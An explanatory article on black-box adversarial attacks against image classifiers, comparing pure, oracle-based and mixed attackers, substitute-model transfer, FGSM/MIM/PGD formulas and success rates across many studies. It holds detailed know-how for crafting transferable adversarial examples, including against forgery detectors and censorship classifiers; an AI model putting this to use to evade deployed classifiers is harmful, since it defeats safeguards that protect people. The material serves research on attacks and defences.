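# Pure, oracle-based and mixed black-box attacks on classifiers: what the attacker knows and how strong each attack is

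## How can someone attack a classifier without seeing inside it?

An image classifier is a program that gives a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters until the network labels example pictures correctly. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered very slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier mislabels it. The easiest way to make one is to use the classifier's parameters. Online classification services do not normally publish these, so an outsider faces a black box, able to submit pictures and see the labels but not the parameters. An attacker can instead train a second classifier to imitate the first, work out the alteration on the imitation, and hope that the altered picture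 also fools the original.

In *Buffer Zone based Defense against Adversarial Examples in Image Classification* (2019), Mahmood, Nguyen and colleagues split these attacks into pure, oracle-based and mixed versions, according to what the attacker can use to build the imitation. They argued that the mixed version is the strongest.

### Labels, scores and small changes

Inside the classifier, a picture $x$ produces a score vector $f(x) = (s_1, \dots, s_k)$, with one confidence score for each of the $k$ classes. The scores lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The classifier $F$ then picks the class with the highest score:

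$$F(x) = \arg\max_i \, s_i$$

The hard label is the classifier's answer without any scores. If a picture scores 0.7 for cat and 0.2 for dog, the hard label is "cat", and an attacker who sees only the label cannot tell how far apart the two scores were.

The attacker starts from a picture that the classifier gets right and adds a perturbation $\eta$, subject to a limit on its size:

$$x' = x + \eta, \qquad \|\eta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\eta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p} \le \epsilon$$

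With $p = 2$ this norm is ordinary straight-line distance. As $p$ grows without limit, it becomes the largest change to any single pixel value, written $\ell_\infty$. Most of the attacks below use this version, in which the attacker may change every pixel, but none by more than $\epsilon$. This bound roughly stands in for the requirement that a human would not be fooled. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes, Mahmood and colleagues set $\epsilon = 0.05$ on a scale where pixel values span a range of 1, which is about 13 levels on the usual scale from 0 to 255. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of grey pictures of clothing, they allow 0.15, or about 38 levels. Many people would probably notice a change of that size, though they would still recognise the item.

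An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack is harder because the classifier must give the specific wrong label the attacker chose beforehand.

### Why the attacker wants gradients

A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). Random noise within the bound seldom changes the label, because the effects of the small changes mostly cancel out. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to show how an attacker can make these effects add up. The model computes a score $w^\top x$ with weights $w$, so a perturbation $\eta$ shifts the score by $w^\top \eta$. If the attacker sets every $\eta_i$ to $\epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(w_i)$, the score rises by $\epsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ is the average size of a weight. With $n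 = 3{,}072$, $\epsilon = 0.05$ and $m = 0.01$, the score rises by about 1.5, although no pixel value changes by more than 0.05. With random signs and weights of equal size, the typical shift would be about 0.03.

A neural network is not linear, but over short distances it behaves enough like a linear model for the same trick to work. The gradient takes the place of the weights. Let $J(x, y)$ be the loss, a number that grows as the network's scores get worse for the true label $y$. The gradient $\nabla_x J(x, y)$ gives, for each pixel value, the direction in which a small change raises the loss. Computing it means running the network backwards from its output to its input, and for that one needs the architecture and the parameters. An attack that uses this knowledge is a white-box attack. The simplest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues, which takes one step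 of the full permitted size:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big)$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$ it gave a convolutional network (the usual type for images) an error rate of 87.15% on CIFAR-10.

One big step relies on the slope staying the same all the way. An attacker can instead take several small steps and recompute the gradient after each. This beats the network under attack almost every time, but the result tends to fit the quirks of that one network and to fail on others. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, added a memory of earlier gradients. Their momentum iterative method (MIM, or MI-FGSM) starts with $g_0 = 0$ and $x'_0 = x$ and repeats two updates $T$ times:

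$$g_{t+1} = \mu \, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x'_t, y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x'_t, y)\|_1}, \qquad x'_{t+1} = x'_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

Dividing by the norm puts the gradients from different steps on a common scale. The decay factor $\mu$ sets how much of the accumulated gradient $g$ carries over to the next step. Directions shared by successive gradients build up in $g$, while one-off fluctuations fade. With $\mu = 0$, the method reduces to iterated FGSM. Setting the step size to $\alpha = \epsilon / T$ keeps the total change within the bound.

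Dong and colleagues made adversarial examples using one network, Inception v3, and then tried them on a related network, Inception v4. Both networks had learned to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection.

| Method | Success on Inception v3 (white-box) | Success on Inception v4 (unseen) |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3% | 28.2% |
| Iterated FGSM | 100.0% | 22.8% |
| MIM | 100.0% | 48.8% |

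Only the right-hand column matters to an attacker who cannot see the target. In that column, the plain iterated attack does worse than the cruder single-step attack.

Three more white-box methods come up repeatedly in this literature:

- Projected gradient descent (PGD), which researchers usually credit to *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), is another iterated attack; it starts from a random point near $x$ and projects the picture back into the permitted region after each step.
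- The Carlini and Wagner attack (C&W) looks for the smallest change that works, by minimising $\|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot g(x')$, where $g$ measures how far the network still is from a wrong answer and a search sets the constant $c$.
- The elastic net attack (EAD) adds a term $\beta \|x' - x\|_1$ to the C&W objective, which favours changes concentrated in fewer pixel values.

### The detour through a synthetic model

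None of these methods can run directly on a target model whose parameters are secret. Some black-box attacks use only queries, estimating the gradient or locating a class boundary from the target's outputs. The attacks covered here work less directly.

The attacker first trains their own classifier, called the synthetic model (other papers call it a substitute or surrogate). Because they know all its parameters, they can use FGSM, MIM or any other white-box method to make a picture that it misclassifies. They then submit that picture to the target. None of these steps requires the target's gradient, so a defence that merely obscures its gradients can defeat white-box attacks and still fail against this one, as *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020) stresses.

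The last step works only because of transferability, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another. Suppose each possible picture is a point on a sheet of paper. The target model's decision boundary is a line across the sheet, with cats on the left and dogs on the right. The synthetic model's boundary is almost in the same place, and a cat picture sits a little to the left of both. The attacker can see only the synthetic model's line and pushes the picture across it. If they stop just past that line, the picture may lie between the two, where the target still classifies it as a cat. Pushing it slightly further puts it on the dog side of both.

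Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured the gap between the decision boundaries of two neural networks that classify handwritten digits. In the adversarial direction, the first network's boundary lay an average straight-line distance of 1.64 from a test picture, and the second network's boundary lay only 0.32 from the first. Their attack moved pictures by 5, far enough to cross both boundaries in a typical case. When the second network's training included adversarial examples (adversarial training), the gap grew to 0.63, still far too small to stop the attack. These are averages, and the gap can be wider for individual pictures.

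The attacker also doesn't need to find one exact direction in which to change the picture. Tramèr and colleagues counted how many mutually perpendicular directions led to a misclassification. For two simple, fully connected networks, they found about 44 per picture on the first network, of which about 25 also worked on the second. For two convolutional networks, the kind people use on images, the figures were only about 15 and 2. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, examined the space around 100 CIFAR-10 test pictures and found that the boundary stays close across subspaces of up to 50 dimensions, with the distance growing slowly and smoothly. This supports the idea that adversarial examples occupy broad regions rather than isolated points. It is indirect evidence for transfer, since they measured each network's boundary separately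 and not the overlap between two.

Researchers are less sure why two models draw such similar lines. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks trained on the same task all come to resemble the same linear classifier. They built adversarial examples on one network and gave them to a much simpler softmax model. When both models misclassified an example, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. But *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025) cites 2017 work by Liu and colleagues in which the linear explanation failed for networks trained on ImageNet. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) lists ten theories of transferability, only one of which is similar boundaries, and notes that researchers tested most of them with weak attacks or against undefended networks. The two-lines picture is best treated as a good guide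 to when transfer works.

Adversarial examples made on one network often fail to fool another. In a benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, MIM examples made on the network ResNet-50 fooled ResNet-50 itself 99.9% of the time. They fooled VGG-16, another convolutional network, 57.9% of the time, and ViT, a transformer with a quite different design, only 14.5%. Networks can use different parts of an image to reach the same label. In a snake photograph from *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability via Component-Wise Transformation* (2025), one network's attention falls on the belly and another's on the head and tail. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports strong transfer between members of one family, such as DenseNet121 and DenseNet201, but an attacker facing a black box cannot count on knowing the family.

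Adversarial training can also reduce transfer far more than the digit experiment suggests. Djilani and colleagues saw the success rate of one of the strongest transfer attacks fall from 87.39% to 2.17% against an adversarially trained ImageNet network. So the attacker has good reason to bring the synthetic model's boundary as close to the target's as possible, and how well they can do this depends heavily on what they have to train it with.

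### Counting successes

The attack success rate needs some care, because classifiers make mistakes without any attacker's help. Mahmood and colleagues therefore count only the test pictures $X$ that the target gets right before the attack. Some defences also have an extra output, the null label $\bot$, with which they mark an input as suspicious and decline to classify it, and a picture that draws the null label does not count as a success. For an untargeted attack the rate is

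$$\alpha = \frac{\text{number of } x \in X \text{ with } F(x') \text{ neither correct nor } \bot}{\text{number of } x \in X}$$

and the defence accuracy is $1 - \alpha$.

Suppose a target labels 900 of 1,000 test pictures correctly. The attacker alters those 900 and submits them. The target gives a wrong label to 540, returns the null label for 90 and still labels 270 correctly. The attack success rate is 540/900, or 60%, and the defence accuracy is the remaining 40%. Accuracy under attack over the whole test set is lower, at (270 + 90)/1,000, or 36%, because it also counts as errors the 100 pictures that the target got wrong from the start.

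Other groups define the rate a little differently. Djilani and colleagues count every change of label, whether or not the first label was right. The perturbation bound affects the rate more than these definitions do. Mahmood and Rathbun (2021), in *Back in Black*, warn against comparing rates across papers unless the bounds match, since an attack with no size limit can reach a near-perfect rate that is a poor guide to how well an attack confined to small changes would do. Wang and colleagues allow changes of 16 levels out of 255 and Djilani and colleagues allow 4, so even their rates for the same attack would not be comparable.

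### What the attacker may have to work with

An attacker can use three things to build a synthetic model. The first is some or all of the labelled pictures used to train the target, which are often public. The synthetic model then learns the same task from the same examples, but it does not match the target exactly, because training goes through the pictures in random order and two runs end with different parameters.

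The attacker may also be able to query the target by submitting a picture and getting an answer. Some services return the whole score vector, but Mahmood and colleagues assume that the target returns only the hard label.

The attacker can also generate new pictures, for instance by slightly changing the ones they have, to train the synthetic model on regions that the original data does not cover. In these attacks, the labels for generated pictures come from the target, so the pictures are of little use to an attacker who cannot query it.

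## What do the pure, oracle-based and mixed attackers each know?

*BUZZ* (Nguyen, Mahmood and colleagues, 2019) is one of several versions of the paper that divided these attackers into three kinds. It uses $\mathcal{X}_0$ for the target model's original training data and $\mathcal{X}_1$ for pictures outside that data, which the attacker chooses and submits to the target. The attacker can choose each picture based on the target's earlier answers.

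A pure attacker has only $\mathcal{X}_0$, with its true labels. An oracle-based attacker has only $\mathcal{X}_1$, with whatever labels the target returned. (Cryptographers call something an oracle if it answers questions without revealing how it works.) A mixed attacker has both sets. If $y$ is the true label of a picture $x$ and $F(x)$ is the target's hard label, the attackers train their synthetic models on

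$$\begin{aligned}
\text{pure:}\quad & \{(x, y) : x \in \mathcal{X}_0\} \\
\text{oracle-based:}\quad & \{(x, F(x)) : x \in \mathcal{X}_1\} \\
\text{mixed:}\quad & \{(x, F(x)) : x \in \mathcal{X}_0 \cup \mathcal{X}_1\}
\end{aligned}$$

The mixed attacker ignores the true labels, even for the original pictures, and queries the target for new ones. If the target misclassifies a frog from its own training set as a bird, the pure attacker trains on "frog" and the mixed attacker trains on "bird". "Bird" is the better label when the goal is to imitate the target rather than to build a good classifier. All three attackers then run a white-box attack on the synthetic model and submit the result to the target.

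Mahmood, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) spell out the capabilities in *Besting the Black-Box*, a later paper on the same defence:

| Attacker | Has the original training data | Can generate synthetic data and have the target label it | Can query the target for labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | Yes | No | No |
| Oracle-based | No, apart from any seed data | Yes | Yes |
| Mixed | Yes | Yes | Yes |

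Despite the "No" in the middle of the first row, a pure attacker can still generate pictures. They can rotate or brighten a picture of a cat and guess that the result is still a cat. But if the target classifies the rotated cat as a dog, they never find out.

The last two columns always agree because labelling synthetic data takes queries, so there are only two resources, data and queries. An attacker with both could skip the synthetic data and use every query to relabel the original pictures. Mahmood and colleagues describe the attack roughly this way in *Beware the Black-Box*, and add synthetic data when the attacker knows only a small part of the training set.

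The "No" for the oracle-based attacker is a matter of degree, because this attacker starts with seed data, a small set of pictures like those the target learned from. The 2017 attack by Papernot and colleagues, the template for this setting, used 150 of them against a classifier of handwritten digits, according to Nguyen and colleagues. Their own mixed attacker, strictly defined, has the entire training set, which for CIFAR-10 is 50,000 pictures. *Beware the Black-Box* includes attackers who hold 1%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training set. One per cent of CIFAR-10 is 500 pictures, so the weakest of these attackers is much closer to Papernot's than to the full mixed one.

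*Besting the Black-Box* also lets the mixed attacker choose from several white-box methods, whereas the 2017 attack used only FGSM. All three attackers can use any of these methods, so this is not a difference in knowledge. If a comparison changes both the data and the method, we cannot tell which made the attack stronger.

A pure attacker submits a final picture to the target but makes no queries before that. *SoK*, a survey of black-box attacks by Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), defines query access as the ability to query the target *before* sending the final input. Its example of an attacker without query access is someone who writes malware to evade a victim's classifier but cannot try it on that classifier first. Query access lets an attacker label training data, and also test a finished adversarial example and discard it if it fails. In the experiments of Nguyen and colleagues, the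 mixed attacker may check candidates against the target while building them, whereas the pure attacker can check them only against the synthetic model.

### The attacker as an algorithm

In an appendix, Nguyen and colleagues borrow the cryptographer's way of stating what an attacker can do. The attacker is an algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ that receives a picture $x$ and outputs a perturbation:

$$\eta \leftarrow \mathcal{A}_T^{\,\xi_D,\,F}(x)$$

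The superscripts list what the algorithm may consult while it runs:

- $F$ is the target, which returns a hard label for any picture submitted to it. The pictures and labels that the attacker collects this way make up $\mathcal{X}_1$.
- $\xi_D$ is a source of labelled pictures, drawn from the same distribution $\xi$ as the target's training data. It hands out at most $D$ of them, and these make up $\mathcal{X}_0$.

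The subscript $T$ limits the attacker's effort. It caps the total of computing steps, queries to the target and requests to the data source.

The attack success rate $\alpha$ is then the probability that the perturbation works on a random picture from $\xi$ that the target classifier labels correctly. For a targeted attack, the wrong label is also random.

The pure attacker, $\mathcal{A}_T^{\,\xi_D}$, is the mixed attacker without access to the target. The oracle-based attacker, $\mathcal{A}_T^{\,F}$, is the mixed attacker without the data source. To allow for seed data, one can instead define it as the mixed attacker with a very small $D$. An algorithm can leave an oracle unused, so the mixed attacker can run any pure or oracle-based attack. At its best, it is therefore at least as strong as either of them, but a given way of training a synthetic model may not make good use of the extra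 information.

The limit $D$ reflects how hard real data is to collect. Someone has to photograph another aeroplane to get a new real image, while a synthetic image takes a little computation and one query. Nguyen and colleagues expect transfer to improve as $D$ grows.

The paper sets no number for the limit $T$ in its experiments, where $T$ stands for whatever effort existing attacks require, and elsewhere it calls the attacker's query access unlimited. Some limit is still necessary, because an attacker with infinite $T$ could scan the boundaries between the classes and reach the best possible success rate from queries alone, and training data would make no difference. No real attacker comes close to that by brute force. With the bound of 0.05 on CIFAR-10, each of the 3,072 numbers in a picture can take about 25 values, so a single picture has about $25^{3072}$ permitted variants, a number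 more than 4,000 digits long.

In the formal definition, the data source draws pictures from the same *distribution* as the training data, so the attacker might receive pictures that the target has never seen. In the experiments, the attacker gets the actual training set and is slightly better informed, because it also knows which pictures the target was trained on.

Cryptographers use definitions like this one to prove that no attacker of a given kind can succeed. Nguyen and colleagues say they cannot do this for their defence, because its security does not reduce to a hard mathematical problem, as a cipher's often does. They use the definition only to state precisely what the attacker has, and they measure $\alpha$ by running particular attacks.

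### What stays secret and what does not

None of the three attackers sees the target's parameters or its confidence scores. If the target is a defended classifier, details of the defence can also be hidden from them. For example, BUZz, the defence that Nguyen and colleagues propose, consists of several networks that each apply their own transformation to the picture and then vote on its label. If they disagree, BUZz returns the null label. The attacker doesn't know which transformations the networks use.

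Withholding the scores rules out attacks that estimate the target's gradient from how the scores respond to small changes in the picture. In *Besting the Black-Box*, Mahmood and colleagues give two reasons for leaving these attacks out. A defence can mask its scores so that the attacks fail although the classifier is no safer, and attacks that need only the label are more practical. But losing the scores makes an attacker considerably weaker. Suya and colleagues report that the best hard-label attack succeeded 20% of the time within 10,000 queries, while attacks that saw every score almost always succeeded. Those attacks work on the target directly, without a synthetic model, so the gap could be smaller or larger for the attackers discussed here.

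The attacker may still know a great deal about the design. Nguyen and colleagues follow the convention in cryptography that the workings of a cipher are public and only the key is secret, since a system that relies on keeping its design secret is fragile. Their attacker knows how many nodes and connections each layer of the target has, how the defender trained it, and the range from which the defender drew the secret transformations. Mahmood and colleagues assume less knowledge in *Beware the Black-Box*, where black-box attackers know neither the architecture nor the parameters.

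In practice the difference is smaller than it sounds, because the attacker in the *BUZZ* experiments doesn't use the architecture. The synthetic model is a small network with four convolutional layers, whatever the target's architecture. Yet the paper cites work by Liu and colleagues in which nearly all adversarial examples transferred between ImageNet networks that shared both an architecture and a training set. An attacker who copied the target's design might well do better, at least against an undefended classifier, so the mixed attacker in the experiments is probably weaker than the one in the definition. Using knowledge of the transformations would be harder. Nguyen and colleagues considered an attacker who trains a synthetic model for every possible transformation, but ruled it out because the number of transformations is exponential.

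### The names in other papers

Most of the confusion comes from the word "adaptive". The abstract of *Besting the Black-Box* calls Papernot's attack "adaptive" and the mixed attack an "enhanced" version of it, but the body uses "mixed" for the latter. *Beware the Black-Box* uses "adaptive" in its text and "mixed" in its table of capabilities for the same attacker, who has training data and hard-label queries. That table has no row for an oracle-based attacker who lacks the training data. Mahmood and colleagues kept "adaptive" when they published the study in the journal *Entropy*. They decline to call an earlier black-box attack adaptive because its attacker had no access to the training data. This usage is strange, since most readers would connect the word with queries.

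*Adversarial Attacks and Defences*, an older survey by Chakraborty, Alam and colleagues (2018), instead uses "adaptive" for the oracle-based attacker, who knows nothing about how the target was trained and has to learn everything by querying it. The survey's non-adaptive attacker corresponds to the pure attacker, who can sample from the training distribution but makes no queries.

The survey also describes a "strict" black-box attacker, who can collect inputs together with the target's answers but cannot choose the inputs. An example is someone who finds a batch of photographs that an online service has already tagged. The survey compares the adaptive attacker to a codebreaker who can have any message encrypted (a chosen-plaintext attack), and the strict attacker to a codebreaker who only has intercepted messages whose meaning they already know (a known-plaintext attack). The three-way split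 does not cover the strict attacker, because $\mathcal{X}_1$ consists of chosen queries by definition. The survey has no name for an attacker with both training data and queries.

| Attacker | Nguyen and colleagues, *BUZZ* | Mahmood and colleagues, *Besting the Black-Box* | Mahmood and colleagues, *Beware the Black-Box* | Chakraborty and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data only | Pure | Pure | Pure | Non-adaptive |
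| Chosen queries only | Oracle-based | Oracle-based, "original adaptive" | No separate name | Adaptive |
| Both | Mixed | Mixed, "enhanced adaptive" | Adaptive in the text, mixed in the table | No name |
| Answers to inputs chosen by others | No name | No name | No name | Strict |

Work on white-box attacks uses "adaptive" in another sense, for any attack tailored to a specific defence. A claim that a defence withstands "adaptive attacks" can therefore refer to at least three different tests.

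### A finer map

Three categories are few for a literature this large. Suya and colleagues collected 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers from 2014 to 2023 and sorted them by four properties:

- whether the attacker can query the target before the final attempt;
- what the target returns: the hard label, the scores of the few most likely classes ("top-k"), or all the scores;
- how far the attacker's own data overlaps with the target's training data, in its pictures or its labels: not at all, partly or completely;
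- whether that data is enough to train a decent model.

The resulting grid has 24 cells, half of them empty. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2024) also presented a poster, again titled *SoK*, at the security conference NDSS that shows the grid with the empty cells in red.

The pure attacker belongs in the cell for no queries, complete overlap and enough data, alongside other attacks that train their own synthetic model. The oracle-based attacker belongs in the cell for hard labels, complete overlap and too little data, where Suya and colleagues list several attacks that train on synthetic data. The taxonomy counts the overlap as complete, even though the attacker lacks the training set, because the seed pictures come from the same distribution.

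The mixed attacker belongs in the cell for hard labels, complete overlap and enough data. The only attacks listed there train a generator, a network that produces inputs or perturbations, on the data and use it to better estimate the target's gradient. None of them trains a synthetic model on both sources. Mahmood and colleagues consider this setting the strongest, but Suya and colleagues remark that attackers with hard labels and good data have received much less attention than attackers with hard labels and no data.

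The grid also includes attackers that the three-way split leaves out. For example, someone attacking a medical classifier might have plenty of data, but only everyday photographs from ImageNet. Suya and colleagues found no attack designed for an attacker with ample data that overlaps only partly, or not at all, with the target's training data, and they cite evidence that attacks can be much weaker without that overlap. The three original definitions avoid this problem because any data the attacker starts with is the target's training data or closely resembles it.

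Other attackers have no data but can download a pretrained model. If its makers trained it on the same pictures as the target, the attacker benefits from the training data without having it. Suya and colleagues record such an attacker as having no data, and judge the overlap with the target's training data by what the downloaded model was trained on. In the three-way split, this attacker would count as pure in effect, though not by definition.

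In one experiment, the target returned its top score along with the label, and Suya and colleagues built an attack to exploit that score. It clearly beat the previous best attack for this setting, but SignFlip, which uses only the label, mostly did better still. In principle, extra information can never hurt, since the attacker can ignore it, but an attack designed to use it can easily lose to a good attack that doesn't.

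The second experiment concerned a published comparison between two attacks with access to all the scores. ODS-RGF, which also used four surrogate models, needed fewer queries than Square Attack, which used none. Suya and colleagues gave Square Attack the same four models. They first tried adversarial examples made on the surrogates, then ran Square Attack only on the pictures for which those failed. Square Attack's average fell from 2,317 queries to 117, compared with 1,242 for ODS-RGF, so the ranking reversed. The same caution applies when a mixed attack beats an oracle-based one, because the result may show only that training data is useful. Judging the mixed attack as a method would require comparing it with other methods that start from the same data and access to labels.

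## How does the pure attack work with training data alone?

The pure attack has four steps. The attacker:

1. chooses an architecture for the synthetic model $G$;
2. trains $G$ on the original pictures and their true labels;
3. takes a new picture $x$ and runs a white-box attack on $G$ to get $x'$;
4. submits $x'$ to the target $F$.

Step 2 is ordinary training. It looks for the parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss as small as possible:

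$$\theta_G = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}_0|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{X}_0} J_\theta(x, y)$$

For CIFAR-10, Mahmood and colleagues trained their small synthetic model on the whole training set for 100 epochs. The target was a ResNet56, a much deeper network, so the attacker's model had a different architecture. The attacker used MIM to alter 1,000 test images that the target had labelled correctly, with ten steps of 0.005 per image, which add up to the permitted maximum of 0.05.

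The attacker does not use the target until step 4. If two companies train classifiers on CIFAR-10 and one puts a secret image transformation in front of its network, the attacker builds the same synthetic model for both. Mahmood and colleagues call the attack "defense agnostic" and consider the pure attacker the least capable in their study of nine defences. A defence that withstands this attack has therefore been tested only in the defender's best case.

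A fixed attack also makes it easy to compare targets. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) uses the same kind of attacker against network traffic classifiers, some based on large language models and others on older methods. All the adversarial examples come from one XGBoost model (a large collection of decision trees), and every target receives the same ones, so differences in the success rate can't come from differences in what the attacker knew.

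### Early experiments on transfer

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that an adversarial example made for one network often fools networks from other training runs too. They split the 60,000 training pictures of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, into two halves and trained three small, fully connected networks. Networks A and B learned from the first half but differed in their layer sizes. Network C learned from the second half and had the same layer sizes as A.

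They altered test pictures just enough for one network to get all of them wrong, then tried these pictures on the other two networks. In a second round, they increased the changes from about 0.06 to 0.1, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1.

| Made on | Tried on | Shared training half? | Error rate, smallest changes | Error rate, enlarged changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | Yes | 26.2% | 98% |
| B | A | Yes | 6.25% | 96% |
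| A | C | No | 5.9% | 43% |
| C | A | No | 8.2% | 27% |
| B | C | No | 5.1% | 22% |
| C | B | No | 8.2% | 50% |

Random noise of the same size as the adversarial changes gave error rates of only 2% to 3%, about the same as on clean pictures. With the smallest changes, most pictures had only just crossed the first network's boundary and did not reach the second's. With larger changes, sharing training data mattered more than sharing layer sizes. Examples made on A fooled B, which shared its data, 98% of the time, but fooled C, which shared its layer sizes, only 43% of the time. All three were the same type of network, so the experiment gives little evidence about how well the attack works when the attacker picks a very different type.

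In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) compared five types of classifier on the same digits: neural networks, logistic regression (a linear classifier), support vector machines (which seek the widest margin between classes), decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers (which copy the labels of the most similar training pictures). They trained five models of each type, each on a separate set of 10,000 pictures. More than 94% of adversarial examples transferred between logistic regression models, and at least 49% between neural networks.

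They then trained one model of each type on all 50,000 training pictures and tested the examples made on each model against all of them. The decision tree misclassified between 47.20% and 89.29% of the examples, depending on which model they were made on, and the neural network between 0.82% and 38.27%. Some of the low figures may reflect a weaker attack, because the examples made on the decision tree changed the pictures much less than most of the others. The other changes were large by later standards. In the first experiment, a pixel could change by 0.3 of the full range, twice what Mahmood and colleagues allow on Fashion-MNIST.

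In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016, cited elsewhere as 2017, the year of its conference) moved from digits, an easy task with ten classes, to ImageNet, which has 1,000. They took five public networks and 100 pictures that all five labelled correctly, made adversarial examples on each network and tried them on the other four. Untargeted examples fooled the other networks between 61% and 95% of the time. Targeted examples, made to produce one particular wrong label, produced that label on the other networks at most 4% of the time.

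Liu and colleagues explain part of this gap by plotting each network's labels across a flat slice through the space of pictures, centred on a photograph of an anemone fish. The regions where the networks classify the picture correctly have similar outlines, which helps untargeted examples transfer. Further out, the wrong labels differ from network to network. Each plot also contains at most 21 of the 1,000 labels, so most target labels do not appear in it.

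To get targeted examples to transfer, they attacked four networks at once and kept the fifth as the target. With $f_i(x')_t$ for the score that network $i$ gives to the chosen wrong label $t$, the attack looks for a nearby picture that makes the average score as high as possible:

$$\max_{x'} \; \frac{1}{4} \sum_{i=1}^{4} f_i(x')_t$$

A picture that fools four different networks probably exploits a weakness they share. The unseen fifth network now gave the chosen label between 11% (GoogLeNet) and 46% (ResNet-50) of the time. The untargeted version fooled the fifth network at least 94% of the time, with smaller changes than the single-network attack needed. The changes were still large, at about 17 levels out of 255 for a typical pixel value in the untargeted attack and about 30 in the targeted one.

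This paper's near-perfect transfer figures come from attacking four networks at once. Mahmood and colleagues cite it for near-perfect transfer between networks of the same architecture, but its single-network results do not show this. The closest single-network test used three ResNets of different depths, and 77% to 87% of untargeted examples transferred between them.

### When the attacker has the wrong architecture

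A pure attacker may have every training picture and still not know what kind of network the target is. Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, measured how much this weakens an attack, using five programs that detect forged pictures of faces, all trained on the same data. PGD succeeded 99.6% of the time on the detector used to craft the attack and 89.8% on detectors with other architectures. The success rate of FPBA, an attack designed for forgery detectors, fell much further, from 85.8% to 59.9%.

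The losses were heavier in an earlier study. In *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) trained 72 networks on three two-class tasks, such as telling cats from dogs, and varied the source of the pictures, the architecture and the balance between the classes. Attacks worked much better when attacker and target shared an architecture, and many nearly failed when they did not. For each task, the researchers also made 336 comparisons between these attacks and crude edits that need no synthetic model, such as blurring a picture or covering part of it with a black square. The crude edits did better in 79 to 101 of these comparisons, depending on the task, mostly when the architectures differed.

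Transfer also depended on the task. It was weak between networks that told bicycles from motorbikes almost perfectly, and strong on the harder task of telling men from women. Class balance mattered as well. When one class had only a fifth of the training pictures, it was much easier to make the target miss that class than to make it assign other pictures to that class.

An attack can be less effective against the target even when the attacker trains it on a model with the same architecture. *NetGuise* (2026) describes a system that disguises internet traffic so that a censor's classifier mislabels it. The disguise worked about 89% to 94% of the time against the exact model used to train the system. The success rate was lower by 5.8% to 14.4% against separately trained models with the same architecture.

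### How much the original data helps

In *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) object that most research on transfer trains the synthetic model and the target on the same data, which makes the attack look more dangerous than it would be to a company that keeps its data private. Unlike the pure attacker in this section, their "pure" attacker does not have the training data.

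They collected about two million pictures for the ImageNet class names from services such as Flickr and Google. After removing irrelevant pictures, they trained synthetic models on groups of up to 25 classes. They then trained another network to produce perturbations that fool several of these models at once. For comparison, they repeated the attack with synthetic models trained on ImageNet itself, as the targets were. The table gives the average fall in the targets' accuracy, in percentage points.

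| Synthetic models | Trained on collected pictures | Trained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18 | 53.89 | 57.80 |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, VGG-11, VGG-16 | 57.13 | 67.50 |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | 58.11 | 71.93 |

Using the target's data made the attack 4 to 14 points stronger. Some of that gain probably comes from the number of classes, because the ImageNet models were trained on all 1,000. Among the models trained on collected pictures, the first group in the table caused a fall of only 33.63 points when each model was trained on two classes. Without the original data, an attacker who collects similar pictures still keeps most of the effect.

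An older test on a commercial service fits with this. Liu and colleagues sent their targeted ImageNet examples to Clarifai, an image-labelling company whose training data and list of labels they did not know. They judged subjectively that Clarifai gave irrelevant labels to 57% of the examples made on VGG-16 alone and 76% of those made on four networks, and labels close to the chosen wrong one to 2% and 18%, respectively.

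Serrano and colleagues trained every detector, both the attacker's and the defender's, on the first collection of forged faces, and took only the pictures under attack from a second collection. PGD still succeeded about 65% of the time on those pictures, and they also report from this that attackers can do without the defender's data. But their experiment does not test an attacker with different training data.

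### Smoother models, and more of them

In the slice that Liu and colleagues plotted, VGG-16 gave wrong labels in a small patch inside the region where it otherwise recognised the fish. None of the other networks had this hole. An attack on VGG-16 can end up in such a hole, and the resulting picture will fool VGG-16 but probably no other network. A synthetic model with smoother scores would presumably have fewer holes.

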